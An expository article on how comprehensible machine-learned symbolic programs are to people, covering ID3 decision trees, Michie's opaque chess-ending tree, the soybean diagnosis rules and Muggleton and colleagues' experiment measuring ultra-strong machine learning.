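# Comprehensibility of machine-learned programs: why symbolic output can still be hard for people to check

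## Learned programs and what it takes to check them

Machine learning is the construction of programs from examples. A programmer gives a learning system past cases with their correct answers, such as plant diseases with their diagnoses or chess positions with their evaluations. The system then builds a procedure, called a learned program, that reproduces those answers and extends to new cases. Some systems store this program as numbers, while others express it in symbols with fixed meanings, such as a branching series of tests, a list of if-then rules or lines of code. The comprehensibility of a learned program is how well people who have studied it can use it to work out its answers on new cases. It matters most when someone has to check whether the program is right before relying on it.

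The American Academy of Arts and Sciences credits Donald Michie, more than any other scientist, with establishing mainstream artificial intelligence in Britain (*Donald Michie*). Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, reported that a chess program learned from examples was fast and accurate but completely opaque to a chess master. The program was entirely symbolic. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, aimed for rules that both computers and people could interpret. They thought it was dangerous to automate air-traffic control or warnings of nuclear accidents without such rules.

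### From examples to a program

*Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) uses a toy problem about Saturday mornings to explain ID3, Quinlan's system for learning decision trees. Each morning has four attributes, or properties that the learner may test: outlook (sunny, overcast or rain), temperature (hot, mild or cool), humidity (high or normal) and windy (true or false). The training set, the cases whose answers the learner receives, contains fourteen mornings. Nine belong to class P, suitable for some activity, and five to class N, unsuitable.

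ID3 has to choose which attribute to test first. It measures how uncertain the class is in a group with *p* cases of P and *n* of N:

I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) log₂(n/(p+n))

For nine and five this comes to 0.940 bits. Splitting the mornings by outlook gives a sunny group (two P, three N), an overcast group (four P, no N) and a rainy group (three P, two N). The average uncertainty left over, weighted by the size of each group, is 0.694 bits, so the test on outlook gains 0.246 bits. Humidity would gain 0.151, windy 0.048 and temperature only 0.029. Outlook therefore goes at the top. ID3 repeats the calculation inside each group that still mixes the two classes, and it stops when every group is pure. The result is this decision tree:

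```
outlook = overcast:      P
outlook = sunny
    humidity = high:     N
    humidity = normal:   P
outlook = rain
    windy = true:        N
    windy = false:       P
```

Temperature has dropped out altogether. To classify a new morning, a person starts at the top and follows the branch that matches until a letter appears. Because a tree of this kind is logically equivalent to a conditional expression in a programming language, Michie could say that the output of the learner "is a program". The same content fits into if-then rules:

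```
IF outlook is overcast                        THEN P
IF outlook is sunny AND humidity is normal    THEN P
IF outlook is rain AND windy is false         THEN P
OTHERWISE                                          N
```

or into ordinary code, here in the language Python:

```
def suitable(outlook, humidity, windy):
    if outlook == "sunny":
        return humidity == "normal"
    if outlook == "rain":
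        return not windy
    return True
```

All three versions test the properties of one case at a time. A logic program can also describe relations between things. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, set out how inductive logic programming (ILP) arrives at one. The system receives positive examples, negative examples and some background knowledge. It then looks for a set of clauses which, together with that background knowledge, logically imply every positive example and none of the negative ones. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), give a small logic program together with two facts about a family. With the people and the variables renamed, it looks like this:

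```
p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
p(A,C)  :- p1(A,B), p1(B,C).
father(tom,anna).   mother(anna,leo).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma between two conditions means "and". So `p1` holds between A and B if A is the mother or the father of B, and `p` holds between A and C if `p1` holds between A and some B and between that B and C. In other words, `p1` means "parent" and `p` means "grandparent", though neither word appears in the program. Names like `p1` are typical of predicate invention, in which the learner introduces an intermediate concept missing from its initial vocabulary.

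A neural network trained on the fourteen mornings would instead hold a table of numerical weights. It would multiply its inputs by these weights and add up the results, in several layers, and training would adjust the weights until the answers were right. Quinlan had already contrasted this kind of learning, which adjusts internal parameters, with learning that acquires structured knowledge. Besold and Uckelman wrote in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) that no method then available could assure anyone that a deep network's internal representations correspond to something people would recognise.

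A seven-line tree looks easier to read than a table of weights, and most of the field has concluded that symbolic output is comprehensible. Muggleton and colleagues observe that AI researchers regard comprehensibility as one of the defining differences between logic-based and statistical representations. Some successes support this assumption. In the 1970s a group in Illinois gave a rule-learning system 307 cases of soybean disease, each with 35 descriptors. By Michie's account, the learned rules misdiagnosed one plant out of 376 new ones, while the rules that the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen had worked out with the group were right 83 percent of the time. Jacobsen improved his rules to 93 percent, then gave them up and adopted the machine's as his reference material, which he could hardly have done if he had found them meaningless.

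Doubts also arose early about rules that people had written themselves. MYCIN, a medical expert system for diagnosing infections, stored its knowledge as several hundred if-then rules. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (1983), pointed out that some of them were there mostly to control when other rules ran. In some rules, the order of the clauses was crucial. The people who wrote the rules had not recorded any of this, and because every rule had the same if-then form, a reader could not tell what purpose each one served.

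### Four things a reader may want

"Understanding a program" can mean several things. Someone using the weather tree may want to work out its answer for next Saturday. She may want to understand the tree as a whole, which means seeing what sort of morning it identifies and how its parts contribute to that. She may want to verify the program by showing that it meets its specification, a precise statement of what it is supposed to do. She may also want to validate the specification by judging whether it matches what people want. The first two aims are close to a distinction Besold and Uckelman draw between explaining one decision and explaining the mechanism behind all decisions.

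One rule from the tree, that a morning is suitable if the outlook is overcast, shows how verification differs from validation. Anyone can apply the rule and verify it against the specification "agree with the fourteen recorded mornings", because four of the fourteen were overcast and all four were suitable. But no one can validate it, however long they study it, because Quinlan describes the activity only as "unspecified". The rule classes an overcast morning that is also hot, humid and windy as suitable, though the training set has no such morning. A sailor might agree and a long-distance runner probably would not, and nobody can say which of them to ask. *Factors Affecting Golf*, a set of University of Regina course notes, has a tree of the same shape learned from fourteen cases about golf. Because those notes name the activity, a golfer could at least begin to dispute the tree.

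The specification also leaves out most cases. Four attributes with three, three, two and two values allow 36 kinds of morning. The training set covers only fourteen of them, but the tree also gives an answer for the other 22. Quinlan prints a second, more complicated tree that fits all fourteen cases just as well. He prefers the simpler one because it is more likely to have caught a real pattern, which is a reasonable choice but could be wrong. For large problems, ID3 learns a tree from a small sample, tries it on the remaining cases, adds some of the cases it got wrong to the sample and starts again. Michie warned that the final program isn't guaranteed to be completely correct unless someone tests it on every possible case.

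A reader can also work out single answers without understanding the program as a whole. To decide whether `p(tom,leo)` holds in the family program above, a patient reader can find that Tom is Anna's father and Anna is Leo's mother and answer yes, perhaps without ever noticing that `p` means "grandparent". A reader who recognises the concept at a glance answers faster, but if he stops reading there, he could easily miss an error. For example, if the line about mothers were missing, the program would recognise only grandfathers on the father's side.

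Verification may require no human understanding. For a chess endgame with a few million legal positions, a computer can work backwards from the finished games and store the true value of every position in a table. A second program can then check the learned program against the table without anyone reading either the learned program or the table. The table serves as the specification, so someone has to make sure it is correct. Michie and Hayes-Michie faced this problem with the ending of king and two bishops against king and queen, which has about a hundred million positions. The only way they knew to validate such a table was to build another from scratch and compare the two. During that work they moved their existing systems to a new type of computer, which exposed discrepancies that took five months to debug. Checking is harder outside chess, where the rules fix the right answer to every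 position. A hospital, for example, has no such table to check a learned program against.

Where no table exists, people who know the subject have to do the checking. Michie described how this worked at his laboratory. An expert supplied examples, and the computer displayed the rules it had learned. The expert then asked herself whether the rules made sense to her and whether she could check them in her head. If either answer was no, she edited the rules or, more often, supplied further examples. Michie said only that an expert who can answer yes to both questions "tends to be satisfied", and a satisfied expert may still have overlooked something.

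A medical case shows how much the expert's outside knowledge contributes. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) discusses a system that checked chest X-rays for signs of Covid-19. Neural networks scored each image for features that doctors recognise, and a decision tree used the scores to make a diagnosis. For one patient the diagnosis was "not Covid", and the stated reasons included a low probability of air-space opacification, a clouding of the lung. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation left out a clouded area in the right upper lobe that was consistent with Covid. The radiologist had no trouble following the tree, but the error seems to have been in a neural network's score, and a person could find it only by looking at the X-ray.

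### Michie's three criteria

In 1988 Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. In Muggleton and colleagues' account, a system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. The strong criterion also requires the system to express what it has learned in symbolic form. The ultra-strong criterion further requires it to teach what it has learned to a person, who must then perform better than someone who studied only the training data.

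Baskar and colleagues note that "weak" means only that a learner is not required to communicate what it has learned, and a weak learner may predict extremely well. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) places most of modern machine learning in this class, including AlphaGo, the program known for winning at the board game Go.

The important difference is between the strong and ultra-strong criteria. The strong criterion concerns only the output. A system passes if its output contains rules, a tree or code, which an inspector can check by opening the file. ID3 passes with both the weather tree and the chess tree that no master could read. The ultra-strong criterion concerns an effect on people, so testing it requires an experiment with people.

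Later authors have blurred this distinction. Baskar and colleagues say that a strong learner must communicate its result in a form that humans can comprehend, and that Michie merely assumed this form would be symbolic. *Learning to Play* requires a strong learner to provide "hypotheses, and explanations". Under either version, the opaque chess tree arguably fails the strong criterion, and the definition includes the assumption that symbols bring understanding. The narrower wording, which requires only symbolic form, leaves that assumption open to test. The top criterion has also been worded loosely. Besold and Uckelman speak of improving "joint performance", which a person could do by passing on the machine's answers without learning anything, although their version also requires that the user come to understand the result. Muggleton and colleagues require an improvement in the person's own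 performance.

Because the standard is tied to people, a program's comprehensibility depends on who reads it. Baskar and colleagues treat intelligibility as a relation between the system, the message it sends and the human who receives it, so a rule that is plain to a plant pathologist may mean nothing to a farmer. Comprehensibility also has to be tested on people, and Michie, on their reading, proposed no way to measure the result. Muggleton and colleagues found no documented attempt to apply the ultra-strong criterion in the three decades before their own. They scored participants on new cases whose correct answers the experimenters already knew. A good score therefore shows that participants learned a rule that gives the right answers, but not whether they would have noticed a wrong rule.

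## The chess program that experts could not read

Michie took up learning from examples because the usual way of building an expert system was slow. An expert system gives advice using a store of specialist knowledge, and in the 1970s a computer scientist normally filled that store by interviewing a specialist and writing down rules. Quinlan estimated that this produced a few rules a day, while a complex task might need hundreds or thousands. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum called this a bottleneck.

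Michie thought the slowness was the lesser problem. His laboratory in Edinburgh tested how well experts could state the rules they worked by, and he reported, without giving figures, that the more complex a skill was, the less of it they could put into words. Yet these experts train apprentices, mostly by taking them through a well-ordered series of examples. Michie wanted to teach a computer in the same way and have it display the resulting rules on a screen. The display was essential because he counted a program as an expert system only if it could explain its decisions in terms that meant something to the human expert.

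### Quinlan's exercise

In 1978 Michie taught a graduate course at Stanford and set the class a problem he believed was too complex to program by conventional means. For the chess ending of king and rook against king and knight, the program had to decide from the pattern on the board alone whether the side with the knight was lost within a fixed number of ply (a ply is one move by one player). Quinlan, who was visiting from Sydney, also tried the exercise and had a working program by the end of term. As a doctoral student he had assisted the psychologist Earl Hunt, whose method of learning concepts from examples most computer scientists had overlooked. Quinlan's ID3 extended Hunt's method.

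In the two-ply version of the problem, the knight's side is lost if the other side can answer every move by taking the knight or giving checkmate. A chess master sees this in a few seconds. In the three-ply version, which starts one move earlier, the master must decide whether the rook's side has any move that leaves its opponent lost in two ply. Michie said masters could take half a minute over such a position and occasionally got it wrong.

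Gaines, in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, reproduces one of the easier problems from Quinlan's series, with 647 cases and only seven attributes. Three of them are true or false, and the other four are distances between pieces, which take the values 1, 2 or 3. The tree that ID3 learned has twenty endpoints. Gaines thought it would be very tedious to explain in words, but he found a shorter rule that is logically equivalent to it. Laid out line by line, it runs:

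```
The knight's side is safe UNLESS
    its king, its knight and the rook stand in line
    AND the rook bears on the king
    AND the rook bears on the knight
    AND (king to knight is 3  OR  knight to enemy king is 1)
    AND (king to rook is 2 or 3  OR  rook to enemy king is 1)
```

A chess player would probably say that the rook attacks the king and knight together, and that the king can neither save the knight nor take the rook. The last two lines mean roughly the same thing, but it takes some thought to see this. The three-ply problem needed 49 attributes.

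### How ID3 chose its tests

The weather tree in the previous section began with a test on outlook, because that test removed the most uncertainty about the class. In general, if a group contains *p* cases of class P and *n* of class N, and attribute A divides it into smaller groups with *pᵢ* and *nᵢ* cases, the information gained is

gain(A) = I(p, n) − Σᵢ ((pᵢ + nᵢ)/(p + n)) · I(pᵢ, nᵢ)

Here I is the measure of uncertainty given earlier. The same calculation settles every later test. Five of Quinlan's fourteen mornings were sunny, two of them in class P and three in class N, so the uncertainty in that group is 0.971 bits. ID3 compares the three remaining attributes:

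| Test | Groups it makes (P, N) | Uncertainty left | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humidity | high (0, 3); normal (2, 0) | 0 | 0.971 |
| Temperature | hot (0, 2); mild (1, 1); cool (1, 0) | 0.400 | 0.571 |
| Windy | true (1, 1); false (1, 2) | 0.951 | 0.020 |

Humidity is the next test on the sunny branch because it separates the two classes there completely. Wind is almost useless on that branch, although it separates the classes completely on the rainy one. A reader therefore has to work out what a test contributes at each place it appears. This hardly matters with three tests, but in a tree with dozens of them, the same attribute may appear in many places and contribute something different in each.

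ID3 looks only one step ahead. Hunt's earlier system explored possible trees to a fixed depth before choosing a test, and it could take into account the cost of each measurement. ID3 takes the attribute with the largest gain, which is fast but, as Quinlan acknowledged, may overlook a better tree. The gain formula does not measure whether a person would recognise the test or think of using it at that point.

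For large problems ID3 worked in the loop described earlier, adding misclassified cases to its sample, called the window, and building a new tree each time. Michie told his audience that ID3 threw the old tree away entirely, which he said many people found shocking, because people prefer to patch a theory when they find an exception to it. Starting again was less work for the machine, but someone who had studied one version might recognise little in the next.

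By 1986 this loop had produced correct trees after only a few rounds for training sets of up to 30,000 cases, though Michie mentioned 19 or 20 rounds for a really hard problem. Quinlan reported that a colleague, O'Keefe, had pointed out that the loop may never settle on a final tree unless the window can grow to include every training case. Quinlan said this failure had not yet happened in practice.

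### "A total blackout"

For the three-ply problem, Quinlan worked out the 49 attributes and gave ID3 a training set of 715 cases. By Michie's account, the computer took 34 seconds to build a tree with 177 nodes, which he equated with 84 tests. If every test had two outcomes, 177 nodes would make 88 tests and 89 answers, so either a few attributes had more than two values or one of his numbers is slightly off. Quinlan had also spent months hand-writing a program that solved the same problem by searching through moves. The learned tree was just as accurate and ran five times faster.

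The comparison slightly favors the machine. As Michie said, the 34 seconds exclude the human work of choosing the attributes. The hand-written program was also the best that Quinlan could do acting as his own chess expert, and a stronger player or a more experienced chess programmer might have done better. Still, a learning system had produced a fast and accurate program for a task that Michie thought nobody could sensibly program by hand.

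Then someone showed the tree to a chess master. Michie said the master could make no sense of it, and described the result as "just a total blackout".

That is nearly everything he said about the encounter. He did not name the master or say how long the master studied the tree, whether anyone had explained the 49 attributes first, or whether the master tried to use the tree on actual positions. The last omission is serious because anyone who understands the attributes can take a position and follow the branches to an answer. Presumably the blackout concerned the tree as a whole, meaning the master could not see why it made those tests in that order or what they had to do with winning a knight. But this is a guess, and an experimenter would have had to test the master with questions to check it.

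Michie said that his laboratory had repeatedly confirmed the effect with other chess material, and that industrial associates had seen it in process control and in finding faults on circuit boards. He described no test of readers in any of these cases. His reports make it believable that large learned trees baffle people who know the subject well, but they do not show how large a tree has to be before this happens, or whether a week's study would help.

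The story also changed slightly in retelling. Gaines quotes a 1991 passage in which Quinlan wrote that the tree was incomprehensible to "human chess experts", but Michie had mentioned only one master in 1984. Quinlan also wrote that ID3 had learned the tree from a complete set of positions, while Michie mentioned 715 cases. These two descriptions may both be correct, because ID3 treats positions with the same values on every attribute as a single case. In Shapiro's later study of another chess ending, for example, 209,718 legal positions produced only 3,196 combinations of attribute values.

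In the same passage, Quinlan agreed with Michie that such a tree does not qualify as knowledge. Michie had reserved the term "concept expression" for a description that is correct, that a computer can evaluate efficiently, and that a person can absorb and use. The chess tree met the first two conditions but not the third. Quinlan's agreement carries some weight because he had invented ID3 and had good reason to favor its output. Gaines went further and wrote that ID3 and its successor C4.5 generally produced large trees or collections of rules that people could not comprehend, even when the trees or rules solved the problem.

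Michie's definition excludes a tree that classifies every position correctly if nobody can learn from it, because he wanted something that a person could use without the machine. One could object that this is a quarrel over a word, since such a tree contains, in some sense, everything there is to know about the question. The definition also doesn't settle whether anyone needs to learn from the tree. Michie accepted that for some applications nobody does, and that a black box would be good enough.

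### The warning about nuclear systems

Michie did not accept this for the control software of nuclear power stations or for NORAD, the American command that watches for missile attack. He had recently taken part in a two-year study for the European Economic Community, which he said had found a worrying degree of opacity in hand-written control software. He thought such software was already too opaque to be safe in many areas. Now a method existed that could produce, in seconds, programs that ran faster than a programmer's best work. He had no doubt that industry would adopt it once it noticed, and the programs would be harder to understand than the ones already causing concern.

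According to Michie and Johnston (1984), in *The Creative Computer*, the computing industry grew 320-fold between 1955 and 1985 and hardware performance for a given price rose a million-fold, but a programmer's productivity rose only 3.6-fold. They concluded that computers would have to write programs themselves, perhaps from stored samples of expert decisions. But they wanted this code to fit what they called the human window, the range of programs whose demands on memory and calculation a person can meet. Otherwise, they wrote, the systems of the next decade would become "so complex and opaque that they will be impossible to control".

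Michie and Johnston's discussion of Apollo 13 suggests they feared that people would lose the ability to override machines. After an explosion crippled Apollo 13 in 1970, people on the ground and on board overrode the computer and brought the spacecraft home. Michie and Johnston also credited the designers for building a system that people could override. But to override a system sensibly, operators have to know what it is doing and recognise when it is about to do the wrong thing.

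Michie's warning was a forecast, and he did not cite any accident that a learned program had caused. But commercial use was growing. His laboratory's version of ID3 was on sale for the IBM Personal Computer, and people had already used this approach to develop expert systems for tasks such as classifying lymphatic cancers. Quinlan reported that the Water Reactor Division of Westinghouse Electric credited a descendant of ID3 with raising its revenue by more than ten million dollars a year. The division used it for nuclear fuel enrichment, which is very different from controlling a reactor.

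A complete table of positions could expose any error in Quinlan's tree, so the chess case also lacks the feature that made the forecast alarming. Nobody can test a missile-warning program on every pattern of radar signals it might receive, and the patterns that matter most have hardly any recorded examples. Readers who notice that something looks wrong in such a program therefore provide a protection that testing cannot fully replace. Michie assumed that people who could understand a program could also check it, but he did not show that they would notice errors.

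### The soybean rules

By contrast, Barry Jacobsen, the plant pathologist mentioned earlier, gave up his own rules for diagnosing soybean diseases and adopted the machine's. Michie took this as a sign that learned rules could be a product in their own right, valuable to experts even if no computer ran them. Michie (1986), in *Technology Lecture. The Superarticulacy Phenomenon in the Context of Software Manufacture*, called a learning system superarticulate if it can spell out a skill more fully than the people who have it. This helps those people only if they can follow the result, and chess experts could not follow the three-ply tree.

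Michie took his accuracy figures for the soybean study (83 percent for Jacobsen's original rules, over 99 percent for the machine's) from a conference paper by Michalski, Chilausky and Jacobsen (1976), in *An Application of Variable-Valued Logic to Inductive Learning of Plant Disease Diagnostic Rules*. The better-known report is by Michalski and Chilausky, in *Knowledge Acquisition by Encoding Expert Rules versus Computer Induction from Examples*, which first appeared in 1980. Its summary confirms that the learned rules did better on a few hundred test cases. Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (1983), published detailed results for 340 cases of 17 diseases:

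| | Rules from experts | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| First choice correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis somewhere in the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| Diagnoses listed per case, on average | 2.90 | 2.64 |
| Cases with no diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |

None of these numbers matches Michie's, but his came from 376 test cases and 19 diseases, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. In both, the learned rules were more accurate than the experts' rules. The size of the lead depends heavily on the scoring. It is about 26 percentage points if only the first choice counts and 3 points if any diagnosis on the list will do. These results also include nothing equivalent to the improved rules that scored 93 percent, so Michie's exact percentages should not be quoted as the result of the whole project.

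Ben-David and Mandel point out that the learning system already had some prior knowledge of the subject from experts. In effect, the study compared experts alone with experts plus a machine. As far as they knew, nobody had repeated the experiment with other learning systems, subjects or experts. Gaines likewise says that the soybean experience "has not been widely replicated".

Marion Edwards applied the experts' rules by hand to the copy of the soybean data in a public archive and could not reproduce the reported results, even for a simple rule such as the one for brown stem rot. In her notes, which Bloedorn forwarded to the archive in *Soybean data explanation* (1992), she explained that the archive's data differed from the data Michalski had used and contained contradictions. In 144 cases the stem was recorded as "normal" but the plant was recorded as having fallen over, probably because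 someone had reversed the codes for yes and no.

Edwards also found a conflict between two rules for phyllosticta leaf spot. The experts' rule required normal or higher rainfall, and the learned rule required normal or lower. Anyone who reads the two rules can see that they disagree, which is an advantage over a table of weights, but they can't tell from the rules alone which is right. When Edwards checked the data, the archive's copy agreed with the learned rule, while a second data set from Michalski agreed with the experts. She concluded that she could not settle the question with the information she had.

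### A readable rule that does not work as it reads

The 1983 report prints one of the learned rules, for a disease called purple seed stain. It gives two alternative sets of conditions. The first set has eight, covering the weather, the growth of the plant, its leaves and its seeds. The second has only three:

```
leaves are normal
AND seeds are abnormal
AND seed size is normal
```

A plant pathologist could understand this at once, and could also see that the second alternative, oddly, identifies purple seed stain without testing for discoloured seeds. It presumably works because few other diseases in the training data spoil the seeds without affecting their size or the leaves. A reader who knows of another disease with the same effect could immediately raise the kind of objection that the chess master could not.

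The rule has a second peculiarity, which its text does not reveal. Read as ordinary logic, it means that a plant has the disease if it meets all eight conditions of the first set or all three of the second. Michalski and colleagues did not apply it that way. Their program gave each set a score, in the simplest case the share of its conditions that the plant met. It then combined the two scores, *a* and *b*, with the formula

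a + b − ab

and considered the diagnosis if the result was above 0.8. Suppose that a plant meets six of the eight conditions and two of the three. Its scores are 0.75 and 0.67, and they combine to 0.92. The program would therefore put forward purple seed stain for a plant that satisfies neither set. Even if another disease scored higher, purple seed stain would still appear as an alternative, because the program listed every diagnosis within 0.2 of the top score.

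A person who had read only the rule would get that plant wrong. The group had a sensible reason for scoring this way, since a disease that usually appears in September is still possible on the last day of August. They also found by experiment that this method worked best for the learned rules. But two people can agree that a rule is perfectly clear and still expect a different answer from the one the program gives. To predict the program's answer, they also need to know the procedure that applies the rule.

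It is unclear how much of this Jacobsen had in mind when he adopted the rules. Michie says that Jacobsen used them as reference material, and Gaines says that the expert decided to use them in teaching. Either use suggests that he found them meaningful, but he could have used them in both ways without working out the program's answer for a borderline plant. His choice is better evidence of understanding than anything Michie reported about the chess tree, because he had to give up rules he had worked hard to improve. However, he was only one expert, and he already knew that the machine's rules had outperformed his own, which may well have made him more willing to accept them.

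Several differences between the two projects could explain why one produced rules that an expert adopted and the other produced a program that experts could not read. The soybean group chose descriptors that a farmer could easily check in the field, such as the condition of the leaves or the colour of a lesion. Each disease had its own rule, so a reader could study one without the others. The chess attributes described relations between pieces, and a single tree combined all of them. Neither project varied these factors separately, so it is impossible to tell from the two cases which difference mattered most.

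### Michalski's demand

In 1983 Ryszard Michalski, who led the soybean work, made comprehensibility a requirement for machine learning in general. He held that induction should produce symbolic descriptions like those a human expert might produce from the same observations, and that people should be able to put them directly into natural language. Duch, Setiono and Zurada (2004) write that machine learning began as a field with this explicit goal, and add that it is not always feasible.

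Quinlan's chess tree was symbolic, and a patient person could turn every branch of it into an English sentence. It still failed Michalski's requirement because no chess expert would have described the ending that way. The requirement therefore rules out inferring that people can understand a program's output just because it is symbolic, an inference that the soybean success might have encouraged.

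Comprehensibility also requires more than simplicity. Any set of examples fits a practically unlimited number of rules, so a learning system needs some way to choose among them. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) notes that Michalski made this point in 1983 and named simplicity as the usual criterion. Quinlan also preferred simple trees, but his reason was accuracy. For a training set of a given size, the theoretical limits on a tree's expected error are tighter if the tree is simple. A learner that prefers simple trees can still produce one with 177 nodes if the problem is hard and the available attributes don't allow a much smaller one.

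How simple a rule seems also depends on how it is written. The same 2018 paper cites the philosopher Post's 1960 warning against judging a theory's simplicity by its linguistic form alone. In Gaines's chess example, a tree with twenty endpoints and a five-line rule give exactly the same answers, but a person might think the problem much more complicated after seeing only the tree than after seeing only the rule.

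Michalski's standard works best where an expert's description already exists for comparison, as it did for soybean diseases. It is much harder to apply to skills that experts have but cannot put into words, which were the skills that had led Michie to machine learning. No master had written down how to recognise a three-ply loss, so there was no human description to compare with a learned one. A master could say whether a new description sounded like chess, but someone would have to teach it to players and see whether they classified positions better afterwards to find out whether it was useful.

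## How to measure whether people understand a program

In 2018 Muggleton and colleagues measured how well people understood programs by adapting the way teachers test reading comprehension, which is to ask questions about a passage, including some it does not answer directly. Participants studied a program and then used it to answer questions about new cases. The share they answered correctly was the measure of understanding. Michie had no such measure for the chess master who could not make sense of Quinlan's tree.

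### The definitions

Let S be a population of people and P a program. Muggleton and colleagues define the comprehensibility of P for S, written C(S, P), as the average accuracy with which people from S can use P to classify new cases "after brief study and without further sight". The cases must come at random from everything the program covers. If *n* people each answer *m* questions and person *i* gets *kᵢ* of them right, the estimate is

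C(S, P) = (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ) / (n × m)

Four more quantities help to explain why a program does well or badly:

| Quantity | Symbol | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection time | T(S, P) | How long people study P, on average, before they apply it |
| Predicate recognition | R(S, p) | How often people find the right everyday name for a concept p that the program presents under a meaningless one |
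| Naming time | N(S, p) | How long they take, on average, to name it |
| Textual complexity | Sz(P) | The number of times that predicate names, function names and variables occur in P |

Textual complexity is the only measure that needs no participants. The "grandparent" program in the first section has one clause with three predicate names and six variables, and two clauses with two names and four variables each, so its complexity is 9 + 6 + 6 = 21. Renaming `p1` as `parent` would leave the complexity at 21, though most readers would find the program easier. Inspection time is also easy to record, and Muggleton and colleagues suggested that a long inspection could indicate poor understanding. In their experiment on family relations, the correlation between time and score was −0.38, so time accounted for only about a seventh of the variation in scores.

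Michie's ultra-strong criterion takes two measurements of accuracy. Let E be a set of examples and M(E) the program that a learner M produces from them. C(S, E) is the accuracy of people who studied only the examples, and C(S, M(E)) is the accuracy of people who studied the program. The criterion requires that

C(S, M(E)) > C(S, E)

*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) calls the difference between the two the explanatory effect. This effect can be negative, as it was in an earlier trial with a simple game.

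### An invented chemistry

In December 2016, 43 cognitive science undergraduates at the University of Osnabrück took a test of about 20 minutes during a lecture. They had a good background in logic and in the programming language Prolog, but none in inductive logic programming. The test asked them to imagine a laboratory that had tried two reactions, q1 and q2, on substances with names like `aa` and `ab`. It listed 21 observations, shown here with arrows in place of the Prolog notation:

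```
q1:  ab→ac  ab→ae  ad→ag  ad→ai  ae→aj  ae→al
     ag→an  ag→ao  aj→ap  aj→aq
q2:  aa→ac  aa→ae  ac→ag  ac→ai  af→aj  af→al
     af→am  ah→an  ah→ao  ak→ap  ak→aq
```

The laboratory had also tested ten pairs of substances to see whether getting from one to the other was exothermic, meaning that it released energy:

```
exothermic:      (ac,an)  (aa,al)  (ab,ag)  (ae,ap)  (aa,ag)
not exothermic:  (aa,ab)  (ad,ai)  (ab,aq)  (aj,ap)  (an,ac)
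```

For this problem the ILP system Metagol learned four rules, which the students saw in Prolog. With arrows again, they are:

```
The pair (X,Y) is exothermic if, for some substance Z:
    rule 1:   X→Z by q1   and   Z→Y by q1
    rule 2:   X→Z by q1   and   Z→Y by q2
    rule 3:   X→Z by q2   and   Z→Y by q2
    rule 4:   X→Z by q2   and   Z→Y by q1
```

A pair is exothermic if two reactions in a row lead from X to Y, whichever reactions they are. This is the family tree from the other experiment with the terms renamed, using q1 for "father", q2 for "mother" and "exothermic" for "grandparent". Students already know what a grandparent is, so the renaming gave them a concept they would have to learn.

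The questions had the same form as those in the family experiment. Five asked whether a statement was true, two asked which substances fitted a description, and all included a "don't know" option. Muggleton and colleagues print only the family version, but one of its questions translates to "For which X is `exothermic(X,an)` true?" A student can work backwards from `an`, which q1 makes from `ag` and q2 makes from `ah`. Nothing on the list produces `ah`, but `ag` comes from `ad` by q1 and from `ac` by q2. The answers are therefore `ad`, by the first rule, and `ac`, by the fourth.

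The experimenters divided the students at random. One group of 22 had to work out the rule from the data, write it down and answer seven questions. They then saw Metagol's rules and answered seven more. The other 21 did an unrelated task, to even out the time and effort, then saw the rules and answered the questions.

Of the 22, only 13 attempted a rule and only one got it right. One student wrote down just the last of Metagol's four rules, which accounts for two of the five exothermic pairs. Another described some pairs that were not exothermic and counted all the rest as exothermic, which wrongly let in two of the five negative pairs. The student who found the correct rules also got full marks on both tests, and Muggleton and colleagues left that student out of the averages:

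| Students | What they had seen | Mean score out of 7 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 who had tried to find the rules | The data only | 1.76 | 2.07 |
| The same 21 | The data, then Metagol's rules | 5.24 | 1.92 |
| 21 who had not tried | Metagol's rules at once | 4.33 | 2.39 |

The rise from 1.76 to 5.24 is too large to be due to chance, but some of it may come from practice, because the same students took a similar test twice. The students who saw the rules from the start had no such practice. They scored 4.33, which was not significantly below 5.24 (p = 0.119) and was 2.57 points above the other group's score from the data alone. In the notation above, C(S, E) was about 0.25 and C(S, M(E)) was between 0.62 and 0.75. In 2025, Ai and colleagues still described this trial as the first empirical demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning.

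Metagol probably had a hint that the students lacked. It learns by filling in templates, and one template that Ai and colleagues describe is

P(x, y) ← Q(x, z), R(z, y)

All four chemistry rules have this shape. If Metagol started with this template, as its output suggests, it had two reactions to put into two slots, which gives only four possible rules, and all four were right. The students had to discover for themselves that the answer was a chain of two steps, which was the hard part. This difference is a reason not to conclude that Metagol is generally better than students at finding rules. It doesn't count against the result, because Michie's criterion concerns what people gain from the machine's output, not whether the contest was fair.

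### What a high score means

The definition requires people to answer without seeing the program again. In the family experiment, however, the screen showed the program again beside the first question, and Muggleton and colleagues do not say that they hid the rules in the chemistry experiment. The observations almost certainly stayed on view, since hardly anyone could memorise 21 pairs of two-letter names in a few minutes. If the rules also stayed on view, students could match symbols as in the worked question and remember nothing afterwards. Following rules on the page is a useful skill, and someone checking a program would normally have it in front of her, but Michie meant more than this when he required the machine to teach.

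The low unaided score may understate what the students understood. A person who guessed at random and never chose "don't know" would average 3 out of 7, from half of the five true-or-false questions and a quarter of the other two. The students who had only the data averaged 1.76, so they must often have chosen "don't know". Some of them may have had a vague but useful idea of the rule and got no credit for it. Both groups scored well above 3 once they had the rules, so the rules clearly helped, but the gap in understanding may have been smaller than the gap in scores.

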